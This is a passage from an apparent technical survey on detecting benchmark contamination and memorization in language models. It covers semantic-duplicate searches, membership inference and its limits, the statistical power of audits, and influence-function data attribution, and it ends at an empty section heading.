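In both versions Janet sells the remaining eggs for $2 each, and the question is how much she earns in a day. The answer is (16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = 18 dollars. The longest runs of words shared by the two full versions are four words long, "muffins for her friends" and "at the farmers' market". The 13-word rule therefore doesn't flag the paraphrase, and even a 5-word rule wouldn't. The longest run of shared characters is about 25, half of what the GPT-4 rule requires.

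Training on such paraphrases can raise scores almost as much as training on copies. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 answered 28.7 percent of GSM8K test questions correctly before training on them, 100 percent after training on the original questions and 95.3 percent after training on paraphrases.

Yang, Chiang and colleagues find paraphrases by searching for similar meaning. An embedding model turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each test question, the team retrieves the training texts with the most similar lists, measured by cosine similarity, and asks a strong language model whether any of them is the same problem. This check is necessary because two history questions can have very similar embeddings but different answers. The team found versions of 8 to 18 percent of the questions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, in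 widely used training corpora, and versions of 12.8 percent in a set of exercises written by GPT-3.5. Training on generated text can therefore contaminate a model even if nobody copied the test.

Some developers now routinely search their training data for test questions. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how NVIDIA searched its post-training data for questions from 30 benchmarks. The team used shared words and embeddings to pick possible matches, which a judge then checked. To test the method, they made over 10,000 altered versions of questions from two benchmarks, including translations and paraphrases, and mixed them with other questions from the same fields. The judge recognized 87.5 percent of the altered versions for one benchmark and 79.1 percent for the other, with one false alarm.

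In the real data, NVIDIA removed 20,671 examples, which were only 0.09 percent of the examples but matched 6 percent of the benchmark questions. The highest contamination rate in *K2-Horizon* is also low, at 0.026 percent of documents, but it is a share of the training data and doesn't show how much of each test was affected.

### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3's data

NVIDIA's altered questions were all made from test questions, but a semantic duplicate in real training data may have been written independently of the test. Spiesberger and colleagues searched for such duplicates in all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a random 1 percent of its pretraining and midtraining data. For each test question, they took 100 texts from the top 0.1 percent by cosine similarity in each of five datasets. A language model then classified each text as a semantic duplicate or not, and a stronger model rechecked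 those classified as duplicates.

They found at least one semantic duplicate for every MBPP question. This isn't very surprising, because the questions involve tasks like computing the volume of a sphere or reversing the vowels in a word, and any large collection of code contains programs that do these things. They also found duplicates for 75.9 percent of 468 problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site whose problems are longer and usually much harder.

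Standard filters would have removed few of these duplicates. The 50-character rule removed the most for CodeForces, 6.5 percent, and the 13-word rule removed 6.1 percent. All the filters together removed 10.9 percent for CodeForces and 0.6 percent for MBPP. These figures probably understate what filters achieve, because the Olmo team had already used one to remove the easiest matches from the midtraining data.

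Filters do badly here because many of the pairs share little wording. In 63 percent of the CodeForces pairs and 43 percent of the MBPP pairs, the two problems look different but the same algorithm solves both. Whether some of these count as duplicates is debatable. One MBPP question asks for the largest surplus of 0s over 1s in any stretch of a string. Its supposed duplicate asks for the largest sum of any stretch of a list of numbers. The same short program solves both once the programmer counts each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1, but thinking to do that is arguably the hard part of the MBPP question.

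Spiesberger and colleagues compared the judge's decisions with 190 pairs they had labeled by hand. The judge recognized at least 96 percent of the pairs that posed the same problem, but it missed 30 percent of CodeForces pairs in which the training problem was a more general version of the test problem. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5 percent of non-duplicates. Because the judge missed more than it wrongly accepted, they describe their prevalence figures as lower bounds.

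That doesn't follow for the share of questions with *at least one* duplicate, because the judge examines hundreds of candidates per question, and even rare false alarms add up. The CodeForces search ended with 1,150 confirmed pairs, about 2.5 per problem. With 500 candidates per problem, a false-alarm rate of half a percent would produce just as many, and a hand check of this size can't rule out a rate that low. The second model's recheck should have removed some false alarms, and a quarter of the confirmed pairs are near-verbatim or simple paraphrases, which are hard to misjudge. Still, the 76 percent figure is less reliable than the one for MBPP, where the judge accepted about 40 percent of the candidates, far more than false alarms could explain.

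### Training on half a benchmark

To measure how much duplicates help, Spiesberger and colleagues split a benchmark in half, trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original questions from both halves and on a control benchmark from a related field. They call it shallow generalization if scores rise on both halves but not on the control.

One of the benchmarks was MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries that its makers generated from logical outlines. To create semantic duplicates, the researchers generated new stories from the same outlines or slightly altered ones. For MBPP, they had a model reword the exercises and write different programs to solve them. For comparison, they also trained Olmo 3 on the texts in its own data that were most similar to the test questions but were not duplicates.

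| Percent correct | Seen half | Unseen half | Control benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, before training | | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| MuSR, exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| MuSR, semantic duplicates | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| MuSR, similar texts | | 68.6 | 25.1 |
| MBPP, before training | | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
| MBPP, similar texts | | 48.8 | 53.1 |

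Training on semantic duplicates raised the MuSR score by 22 points, even on mysteries the model hadn't seen in any version. Training on texts that were merely similar made almost no difference, so training on the same topic doesn't explain the gain. But the comparison with similar texts is a weak test for MuSR, because nothing in Olmo 3's data was close to it. The highest cosine similarity was around 0.4, and the researchers found no puzzles like MuSR's when they read the top matches.

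The control benchmark is a bigger weakness. Olmo 3 scored 28 percent on it, and guessing would give about 24, so the control may have been too hard to show an improvement in reasoning. For MBPP, the control was another programming benchmark, which the model could handle. Training on semantic duplicates raised the control score by 12 points, more than it raised the MBPP score, so this generalization wasn't shallow by the researchers' own definition.

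Results differed again on the third benchmark, ZebraLogic. Exact copies raised accuracy from 36.9 percent to 48.4 percent on the seen half and 43.4 percent on the unseen half, although many "unseen" puzzles were already in Olmo 3's data. Semantic duplicates barely helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy to about 28 percent. The control used science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles.

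These experiments used far more duplicates than training data normally contains, so the researchers also estimated a realistic rate. Among the 0.1 percent of texts most similar to an MBPP question, about 40 percent were duplicates of it, or about 4 in every 10,000 texts overall. At that rate, they trained three models on 10,000 examples, made up of 9,500 ordinary post-training examples and four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries. After ten passes through the data, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 mysteries than models trained only on ordinary examples. Olmo 3 showed no difference after five passes, and part of its later gap arose because the comparison model got worse.

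Duplicates of MBPP questions occur naturally in this data at the rate of 4 in 10,000, but duplicates of MuSR questions appear to be nearly absent. So the experiment shows how much a MuSR score would rise if the benchmark were duplicated as widely as simple programming exercises. Other developers' data may contain more duplicates than Olmo 3's, since many developers deliberately generate rewritten text, but the researchers could search only Olmo 3's data.

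### Whether shallow generalization is memorization

A gain on mysteries that the model never trained on is by definition generalization, however narrow. The results for Qwen3.5, another of the three models, separate generalization from memorization. After training on exact copies of half the mysteries, it got 100 percent right on that half and 75 percent on the other, compared with 62 and 63 percent for the version trained on ordinary examples. The 12 points it gained on unseen mysteries are generalization, and the further 26 or so on the copied ones are memorization. With semantic duplicates, it gained 15 points on the duplicated half and 11 on the other, so little of the gain depended on having trained on a particular mystery.

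The models may have learned a rule that works only for this kind of puzzle. MuSR's stories each have two suspects and give facts about their means, motive and opportunity. A model that learns to check which suspect has all three can solve new mysteries from the same generator, but the rule would be of little use with most detective stories.

Someone who wants a model to solve MuSR mysteries can trust a higher score, but it would mislead someone who treats MuSR as a measure of general reasoning. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend also reporting a control benchmark from the same field on which the model scores well above chance. They acknowledge the objection that narrow generalization may be good enough in practice if developers can include every common task in the training data.

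### Frequency and accuracy

Researchers can also count how often a question's terms occur in the training data, instead of searching for the question itself. A model that applies a rule should do about equally well with rare and common terms, while one that relies on remembered examples should do better with common terms. Researchers first tried this on arithmetic and on obscure facts. For example, if a model multiplies by 24 much more accurately than by 23, and 24 is much more common in its training data, the model probably isn't using the method children learn in school.

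*Word Frequency Does Not Predict Grammatical Knowledge in Language Models* (2020) compared how well three models handled different nouns in ten grammatical tasks. Some nouns were over 10,000 times as common as others, but frequency explained no more than 0.1 percent of the variation in performance. This suggests that the models had learned rules that apply to nouns in general, or at least that they needed few examples of each noun.

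The frequency of text in training data can also distort test results, even when it is unrelated to the knowledge being tested. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) found that a model with 12 billion parameters completed sequences of words more easily if they were more frequent in its training data. In that data, "c)" is about twice as common as "d)", and "is" is more common than "are". A model may therefore favor one answer to a multiple-choice question, or one sentence in a minimal pair, only because its label or wording is more common in the training data.

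Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, compared counts in the training data with the probabilities that a model gives to correct answers. They collected pairs of phrases with related meanings, one from a question and one from its answer, and calculated for each pair

P(answer phrase | question phrase) = *C*(both phrases) / *C*(question phrase)

where *C*(both phrases) is the number of training documents that contain both and *C*(question phrase) is how often the question phrase occurs. If a question phrase occurs 1,000 times and 300 documents contain it together with the answer phrase, the result is 0.3. They then ranked the pairs by this number and by the probability that the model gave to the answer phrase. They call the correlation between the two rankings distributional memorization. It is 1 if the rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

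Wang and colleagues applied this to the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and a public training corpus. On trivia questions, the correlation reached more than 0.35 and grew with model size. On the more factual questions in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, it exceeded 0.25 but shrank as models grew. It wasn't statistically significant for translation or GSM8K. They conclude that models rely more on memorization for facts and more on generalization for translation and reasoning.

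The evidence of generalization is reasonably good for translation, where larger models translated better while producing more pairs of phrases that never occur together in the training data. It is much weaker for GSM8K, because the Pythia models got fewer than 5 percent of those problems right. Wang and colleagues define generalization as the opposite of distributional memorization, so a model whose probabilities are mostly noise will appear to generalize.

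Accuracy also rose with the number of matching phrase pairs on all four kinds of task, at least for the larger models. (For GSM8K, accuracy meant how closely the model's reasoning resembled the reference solution.) As Wang and colleagues point out, the increase could mean that models memorized more or that they generalized better after training on more relevant text. A frequency effect alone therefore doesn't show memorization.

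They also reworded the instructions. On trivia questions, models scored higher when the wording resembled the training data than when it differed from it, by 0.3 to 19 points depending on the model. On GSM8K, models scored higher with the unfamiliar wording, but by less than 2 points, and no score was above 8 percent.

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) uses a simpler version of the measure. It compares a model's predictions with those of an ∞-gram model, which predicts each token from the longest stretch of preceding text that occurs in the corpus. This avoids matching questions with answers, but Wang and colleagues found that the ∞-gram model explained the Pythia models' probabilities less well than their own phrase pairs did. Tiwari and colleagues object that building tables of phrase pairs is largely infeasible for the corpora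 used to train today's commercial models.

### Searches that find nothing

Researchers can now search some public training corpora in seconds. Infini-gram counts how often a sequence of words of any length appears in a corpus. OLMoTrace, from the Allen Institute for AI, marks the parts of an Olmo model's answer that occur word for word in its training data. A match shows where the model could have learned the wording, but a common phrase may match thousands of documents that did not affect the answer.

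A search can return a count of zero for text that is in the training data. Wang and colleagues found that infini-gram's approximate method for counting pairs of phrases sometimes missed rare pairs, so they used a slower but exact tool for those.

A correct count of zero rules out only the kind of match that the search looked for. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) used the 13-word rule to check whether contamination explained the benefit of a method for selecting training text. Leaving out 163 matching test questions changed that benefit only from 2.05 to 2.10 percentage points, which is good evidence that verbatim copies weren't responsible. But the paraphrase about Janet's ducks has no overlap by that rule, and training on such paraphrases took Llama 2 to 95 percent. The paper therefore goes too far when it argues that a model can't have memorized the test questions if its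 training data has no overlap with them. *MidTool* makes the more careful claim that its search limits only verbatim overlap.

How much of the data a search covers also matters. Spiesberger and colleagues searched all of Olmo 3's post-training data and found nothing resembling a MuSR mystery. But they searched only 1 percent of the pretraining data, so the rest could contain similar mysteries. Developers can search all their training data, and they can estimate how many duplicates their method misses by planting altered questions, as NVIDIA did.

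## Detecting exposure when the training data are secret

An outside researcher who can't search a model's training data can still study how the model behaves on a text. Membership inference means guessing from that behavior whether the text was in the training data. Researchers have long used it to test whether models leak private records, and they now use it to look for contaminated benchmarks too. Some methods need only the text the model writes, while others need the probability it gives each token. Major providers increasingly restrict or disable access to those probabilities, as Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues note in *Uncovering the Tells* (2026).

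### Four signs of exposure

Training makes a model better at predicting its training text, so researchers look for texts on which its loss is unusually low. The loss on a token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token, and the loss on a text is the average over its tokens. Under the null hypothesis that the model was not trained on the text, its loss should be about the same as on comparable texts it was not trained on. But a text can also have a low loss because it is easy to predict, like a software license or a list of months. Lau and colleagues compared several methods on 11 open models with public training data. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a dataset the model was trained on above one it wasn't, so guessing would score 0.5. Loss alone scored 0.585, and adjusting it for how much a file-compression program could shrink the text raised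 the score to 0.759.

Researchers can do better by training comparison models with and without the item, but this is practical only for small models. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, tested such methods on image classifiers. Methods that seldom raised false alarms on the whole dataset raised them far more often, in some cases several thousand times as often, on unseen images that closely resembled a training image. A positive result therefore points to a group of similar items rather than to one of them. This is a serious problem for someone suing over a particular photograph, but it matters less for a benchmark, because training on a reworded copy of a test question also spoils the question.

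Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, test for exposure in a way that doesn't depend on how predictable the questions are. If a benchmark's questions were published in random order, a model that never saw the file would assign that order a higher probability than other orders only by chance. To test this null hypothesis, they split the benchmark into about 50 blocks of consecutive questions and compare the log probability of each block's published order with the average over shuffled versions. A t-test then checks whether the published order scores higher by more than chance would explain.

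They tried this on a 1.4-billion-parameter model they had trained on Wikipedia text with ten test sets mixed in. The test detected all seven sets that appeared at least 10 times and none of the three that appeared once. In another experiment, detection became reliable at about four copies.

The order test can give a false positive if the published order wasn't random. Some files group questions by topic or put near-identical questions together, and a good language model may assign such an order a higher probability than a shuffled one without having seen it. Oren and colleagues suspect that at least 14 of the 57 test files in MMLU have a non-random order. They found little evidence of exposure in real models. Their lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral 7B on a set of easy science questions, which is borderline after dozens of tests. By contrast, *MEGAVERSE* (2023) reports that the same test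 flagged several multilingual benchmarks in the instruction-tuned 7B versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral. One of them, XQuAD, has several questions about each paragraph, so its order may not be random. But the test did not flag the base version of Gemma, which should also assign a higher probability to a non-random order.

A model that has memorized a test question can often finish it when given the first half. If the model never saw the question, its completion should differ from the original about as much as another writer's would. But predictable wording and near-duplicates can also produce a match, as in Liu and colleagues' deletion experiment. The method also misses many texts the model was trained on, because models rarely memorize ordinary prose they have seen once. When Lau and colleagues gave models 50 tokens of a text and measured how much of the next 50 they reproduced, the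 method scored 0.73. It gave high scores mainly to repetitive material such as GitHub code.

Djiré and colleagues looked for a drop in performance on reworded test items as a sign of memorization. Their null hypothesis is that the model hasn't memorized the item, in which case its score should barely change. They reworded each prompt in five increasingly different ways, or renamed more and more variables in a program, and recorded the largest drop from one version to the next. StarCoder, whose training data included the programming benchmark APPS, had a drop of about 0.8 on that benchmark, far more than other models, so the method can work. But a large drop can also mean that the model lacks the skill or that the rewriting made the task harder, since random variable names remove hints that a programmer would use.

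A small drop is also ambiguous. Many researchers suspect that Defects4J and CVEFixes, two collections of real software faults, have leaked into training data, yet Djiré and colleagues found unexpectedly small drops on both. They take this as a sign of generalization, but concede that a model trained on very many copies of an item might tolerate small changes to it, which would make heavy memorization look like generalization.

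### Why nobody can measure the false alarm rate

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that signs like low loss can't prove that a model trained on a given text. The accuser has to show that the test rarely flags a model that did not train on it. For a text *x*, that means knowing

false positive rate = P(the test flags *x* | the model trained on the same data without *x*)

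To measure this, someone would have to train such models, as in a removal experiment. An outsider doesn't have the data, and retraining a large commercial model many times would be too expensive.

Researchers have therefore tried to estimate the false positive rate from texts that can't have been in the training data, such as articles published after the data were collected. But newer articles mention newer events, so the model may predict an older article better for that reason alone. Even without this problem, the rate for other texts may differ from the rate for *x*. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that training without *x* leaves the loss on *x* at 0 or 1 with equal probability, depending on randomness in training, while the loss on every newer text is 1. A test that flags any loss below 0.5 would never flag a newer text, so its estimated false positive rate would be zero, even though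 the true rate for *x* is one half.

Limiting the comparison to texts published just before and just after the cutoff makes the two groups more alike. But this works only for texts from that period, and the developer may have collected the source of those texts years before the cutoff.

Maini and colleagues proposed comparing the probability a model assigns to a published text with the probability it assigns to drafts the author kept private. Zhang, Das and colleagues object that publishing a text changes what other people write. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list that also included Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but not on her books would still assign a higher probability to the Harry Potter version, because Wikipedia has many pages about Harry Potter and none about Leo Osborne. Measuring the false positive rate would require rewriting every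 such page with the other name and training again. The same objection applies to the authors who sued OpenAI and cited ChatGPT's ability to summarize their books as evidence, since ChatGPT could have learned the plots from other people's summaries.

This is a demanding standard, meant for convincing a judge. A researcher deciding whether to rely on a benchmark score can act on weaker evidence, and a suspicious result may be reason enough to use a different benchmark.

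### Planted strings, watermarks and recitation

Zhang, Das and colleagues accept three kinds of evidence, because in these cases the accuser can limit the false positive rate without training another model. One is a planted string. Suppose a news site adds a random code to each article, drawn from *N* possible codes, and later ranks all *N* by the model's loss. If the model never trained on the code, the chance that the real one is among the *k* lowest is at most

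*k* / *N*

With 1,000 possible codes, treating a rank in the lowest 10 as a sign of exposure gives a false positive rate of at most 1 percent, because only 10 codes can rank that low for any model and the site drew its code without regard to the model. The code must be meaningless and hidden from readers, for example in the page's HTML, so that nobody repeats it elsewhere.

The order test works the same way. If a benchmark's makers shuffled its questions before publishing them, the published order is one random choice among many possible orders, and the test's false positive rate is controlled. Oren and colleagues therefore urge benchmark makers to shuffle their questions and to say that they did.

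A watermark spreads the random choice over a whole text. A secret key divides the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, and the software that produces the text chooses green words slightly more often. A model trained on enough of this text will also produce more green words, and a statistical test can detect the excess. According to Zhang, Das and colleagues, this can work even when only 5 percent of the training text carries the watermark. Planted strings and watermarks must both be added before publication, so they can't help with benchmarks that are already public.

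Verbatim extraction needs no preparation. If a short prompt makes a model produce a long and unusual passage, the model is very unlikely to have done so by chance. Zhang, Das and colleagues put the false positive rate at roughly the number of prompts tried divided by the number of plausible continuations. Continuing "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8" isn't evidence of exposure, because there is only one plausible continuation, whereas the opening of a news story has a vast number. GPT-5.2's recitation of the Django password check is evidence of this kind, but it is weaker than a 50-token passage because a short line of code has fewer plausible alternatives. Even a long recitation doesn't show which document the model learned the passage from, because other documents may contain nearly the same text.

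### How much exposure an audit could have missed

The opposite error is to assume a model is clean because an audit found no evidence of exposure. Oren and colleagues' model had trained once on three of the test sets, and their test did not detect any of them. An audit's power is the chance that it detects exposure when there is some. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, calculate how power depends on the size of the benchmark and the quality of the score.

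Suppose a model has trained on a fraction α of a benchmark's questions. An auditor gives each of *m* questions a score, such as its loss, and compares the average with what unseen questions would get. Let *e* be the gap between the average scores of seen and unseen questions, in standard deviations of the unseen scores. Because only a fraction α of the questions were seen, the overall average shifts by α*e* standard deviations. By chance alone, an average of *m* questions varies by about 1/√*m*, so the shift is α*e*√*m* times the noise. To limit false alarms to 5 percent, the auditor has to ignore shifts smaller than 1.645 times the noise. To catch real exposure 80 percent of the time, the expected shift must be larger than that by another 0.841. The two numbers add up to 2.486, so the smallest fraction that the audit can reliably detect is

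α ≈ 2.486 / (*e*√*m*)

With *e* = 0.5 and 1,000 questions, this is 2.486 / (0.5 × 31.6), or about 16 percent. If the model had trained on 100 of the 1,000 questions, the audit would probably miss it. Because of the square root, detecting half as much exposure takes four times as many questions. Detecting 1 percent exposure would take about 247,000 questions, far more than almost any benchmark has.

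HumanEval has only 164 programming problems. With a weak score (*e* = 0.2), the smallest fraction of them that an audit could detect in the training data is 2.486 / (0.2 × 12.8), or about 97 percent. If a model had trained on half of the problems, the audit would miss it nearly two-thirds of the time.

These figures also hold only if the auditor knows exactly how the model would score on unseen questions. If the auditor has to estimate that score from 250 clean questions, 1,000 test questions give only as much precision as 200 would if the score were known, and the 16 percent becomes 35 percent.

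The value of *e* depends on what the model trained on. Shihab and colleagues gave a small model extra training that included four copies of each reading-comprehension question, and compared it with a model that had the same extra training without the questions. Exact copies separated seen from unseen questions by about 1.0 standard deviation, paraphrases by 0.7 and copies with scrambled word order by 0.4. Training on the answers alone produced no measurable separation. If *e* is zero, no number of questions is enough, so this kind of audit could miss a model that trained on an answer key.

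The formula was too optimistic for small audits. Shihab and colleagues trained small models further on half of a set of Wikipedia or news texts, then used the formula to calculate how many texts an audit needed to detect 20 percent exposure with 80 percent power. It gave numbers between 14 and 72. In all nine experiments that passed their validity checks, the real power was lower, ranging from 1 to 74 percent. Where they could determine how many texts the audit actually needed, the formula's answer was typically about 60 percent of that number. They suspect that its bell-curve approximation fails with so few texts and that their significance test was too strict, but they did not separate the two causes. Simulating the planned audit on texts whose exposure was known worked much better. The formula may be more accurate with 1,000 questions, but its answers are best read as the least exposure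 an audit might detect under good conditions.

Nobody outside the company can measure *e* for a closed model, because that requires comparing texts the model is known to have seen with similar texts it is known not to have seen. An auditor can only assume a value for *e* and report what the audit would have detected at that value. Without the comparison, it is hard either to prove exposure or to rule it out.

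### How often audits are right

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three methods on 25 models. Each method had to decide whether a model had trained on a particular part of a dataset. Of the 335 outcomes with a known answer, 201 (60 percent) were correct.

| Method | What it compares the suspect texts with | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | Similar texts that the model hasn't seen | 105 of 144 |
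| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | Imitations written by another model | 25 of 47 |
| CoDeC | The same texts, preceded by another example from the dataset | 71 of 144 |

LLM Dataset Inference, Maini and colleagues' method, combines several membership scores over many texts. It got 28 of 32 outcomes right when the comparison texts were a random sample from the same source. On the open model OLMo 2, it had to compare each benchmark's practice questions with its test questions. It correctly flagged the practice questions of GSM8K, but it also flagged those of MMLU and DROP, which Zarzecki and colleagues say the model never trained on. It got 12 of 18 outcomes right, whereas answering "not trained on" every time would have got 15 right. Zarzecki and colleagues suspect that the practice and test questions differ in style or difficulty. The method may have been right about DROP, since the Olmo 3 team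 had to filter DROP's practice questions out of its own data, and the earlier OLMo 2's training data may have included them too.

The method also failed to detect exposure in any of seven medical models that had trained on the practice questions of MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

Post-Hoc Dataset Inference failed because benchmarks contain too little text. When the generator had only 2,000 documents to learn from, its imitations were so poor that a simple classifier could usually tell them from the originals. When it had nearly all of the source text, correct outcomes in one set of tests rose from 12 to 23 out of 32. CoDeC relies on the idea that an example from a dataset helps a model less if the model was trained on that dataset. It gave equally high scores to text the model had trained on and to unseen text from the same source. Like the methods that Rezaei and Liu studied, it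 seems to detect familiarity with a kind of text.

Zarzecki and colleagues also audited models whose developers haven't fully disclosed the training data. LLM Dataset Inference flagged the GSM8K practice questions in every family except Google's Gemma 3, which also had lower CoDeC scores. They infer that Gemma 3 probably did not train on those questions. The contrast with the other families is some evidence for this, but LLM Dataset Inference had missed the MedQA questions in all seven medical models.

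Lau and colleagues developed a version of CoDeC that doesn't need probabilities. The model predicts the next word at 16 places in each text, with and without related texts in front, and the method counts how often the added texts turn a right guess into a wrong one or the reverse. On the 11 open models it scored 0.95, although the unseen datasets were newer than the seen ones, which may have made the task easier. It worked much less well on commercial models. Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 mostly replied as an assistant instead of continuing the text, and they gave the right next word at only about 1 percent of the places, so the audit was unreliable. For Kimi K2.6 and two DeepSeek models, the datasets that Lau and colleagues expected to be in the training data scored about the same as datasets from 2026.

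Those results don't rule out exposure. As models get better at predicting ordinary text, the added texts can change fewer of their guesses, so the method becomes less sensitive. It also requires the auditor to write the beginning of the model's reply, which some providers no longer allow for their newer models.

An outsider can therefore sometimes show that a model trained on a text, for instance if it reproduces a long passage or has an improbably low loss on a planted string. Showing that it didn't is rarely possible. An auditor who finds nothing should also report the smallest exposed fraction that the audit could have detected, though for a closed model that figure depends on a guess about *e*. A developer with complete training records can search them instead, and Zarzecki and colleagues conclude that openness about training data remains the most reliable basis for saying that a benchmark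 is clean.

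## Tracing behavior back to training examples

A developer with complete training records knows what a model trained on, but not which examples produced a given behavior. Data attribution methods try to estimate this by scoring how much each training example contributed to one behavior, such as a correct answer or a preference for a grammatical sentence. The most direct way to get a score is to leave the example out, retrain the model and measure the difference in behavior, as in the counterfactual definition of memorization. Scoring every passage this way in a corpus of 365 million would take 365 million training runs. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s, estimate all these differences from a single trained model.

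### The influence function

Training looks for the parameters θ that make the average loss over *N* examples as small as possible. Suppose that one example *z* counted slightly more than the others. The best parameters would shift a little, and the model's behavior would change with them. If *f* is a number that measures the behavior, the rate at which it changes as *z* gains weight is

influence of *z* on *f* = −∇*f*(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ)

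Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, give the derivation. Reading from right to left, the parts of the formula are:

- ∇*L*(*z*, θ), the gradient of the loss on the training example. For every parameter, it gives the rate at which the loss on *z* would rise if that parameter increased. Training on *z* pushes the parameters the opposite way, which is why the formula has a minus sign.
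- *H*⁻¹, the inverse of the Hessian. The Hessian describes how sharply the average loss over all the training data curves in each direction, and its inverse converts the push into a movement. If moving a parameter would spoil the predictions on many other examples, the parameter hardly moves. If the other examples barely depend on it, it moves a long way.
- ∇*f*(θ), the gradient of the behavior, which converts the movement of the parameters into a change in the behavior.

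Removing one of *N* examples takes away a weight of 1/*N*, so the predicted effect of removal is minus the influence divided by *N*.

A model with a single parameter shows how this works. It predicts the numbers 1, 2 and 6 with one guess, and its loss on each is half the squared error. The best guess is the average, 3. The behavior being traced is the guess, so its gradient is 1. The Hessian is also 1, and the gradient of the loss on the 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, so the influence of the 6 is 3. The formula predicts that removing the 6 will lower the guess by 3/3 = 1, to 2. The guess would actually fall to 1.5, the average of 1 and 2. The formula gets the direction right but underestimates the change, because it extrapolates in a straight line from a tiny change in weight. With 1,000 numbers, the error would be a tenth of a percent of the true change.

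### Approximations for large models

The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 8 billion parameters, that makes 64 quintillion entries, far too many to store or invert. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers of the network as independent. It approximates each layer's part of the Hessian by combining two matrices small enough to invert easily, one calculated from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. The approximation made influence functions usable on models with up to 52 billion parameters, though the team included only some of the layers and searched only a fraction of the pretraining data.

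The method also requires a gradient for every training example it scores, and each gradient contains one number for each of the model's parameters. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) compressed each gradient to 65,536 numbers. Their method, TrackStar, could then score all 365 million passages that an 8-billion-parameter model had trained on, though the compressed gradients still took up 87 terabytes.

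### Reweighting and retraining

In the example with three numbers, there is one best guess and the model has found it. In a neural network, however, many parameter settings fit the training data about equally well, and developers usually stop training before the loss reaches its minimum. The Hessian may then have no usable inverse, so researchers add a damping term, which also keeps the estimate close to the current parameters.

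*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) compared the formula's estimates with real retraining. They matched well for a simple statistical model but poorly for neural networks. Three things caused most of the gap. Real retraining starts from random parameters, while the formula starts from the trained model. The damping term keeps the parameters near their trained values. And when training resumes, the model also keeps learning from the other examples, an effect unrelated to the removal. The straight-line extrapolation and the inexact inverse contributed much less.

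Bae and colleagues found that the formula accurately predicts how the trained model would change if someone adjusted it to fit one example less well while keeping its parameters and other predictions nearly unchanged. A high score therefore means that the trained model's behavior is sensitive to the example. It doesn't establish that a model trained without the example would behave differently, which the definition of memorization requires.

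Other methods follow the whole training run, not just the final model. *How Faithful is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested such methods by repeating training runs with one example left out of one step. The existing method assumes a simpler rule for updating the parameters than the one developers now use. When the researchers trained GPT-2 further on Wikipedia text, the method's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.37 to 0.48 with the true effects. Using the right update rule raised the correlation to between 0.73 and 0.84. For a Llama model with a billion parameters, the corrected method reached 0.67 at the lowest learning rate but only 0.28 at the highest. Errors also accumulate over later steps, so the effects of early examples are the hardest to estimate.

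Scores for single examples also share a weakness of the counterfactual definition, since each copy of a widely repeated fact gets a low score.

### Answers and procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ruis, Mozes and colleagues used influence functions to investigate whether models solve mathematical problems by retrieving answers from their training data. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Ranking all the pretraining documents for a single question would take about as much compute as pretraining, so they used a sample of 5 million documents, or about 2.5 billion tokens. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 reasoning questions, which involved two-step arithmetic like (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line between two points, or solving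 a simple equation.

The researchers then looked for the answers in the 500 most influential documents for each question.

| Answer among the 500 most influential documents | 7B model | 35B model |
|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 55% | 30% |
| Reasoning questions | 7.4% | 0% |

For reasoning questions, the influential documents more often showed how to solve that kind of problem. One was a JavaScript function that calculates a slope as `(y2 - y1) / (x2 - x1)`. Documents that gave the procedure for slopes, in code or as a formula, ranked in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, while different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. Control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no calculation mostly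 didn't show this pattern.

The absence of answers from the highly ranked documents is weaker evidence than the presence of procedures. For arithmetic, Ruis and colleagues confirmed that the sample contained steps such as 7 − 4 = 3 that hadn't ranked highly. For slopes and equations, they found only three such steps, so there may have been few answers to rank. A model could also memorize a sum that appears on many web pages without any one copy having much influence. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the models might rely on rare documents that the sample missed, although they think this unlikely for such simple mathematics. They examined only pretraining data, but today's models are also trained to reason at length through reinforcement learning.

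### Finding the indirect evidence

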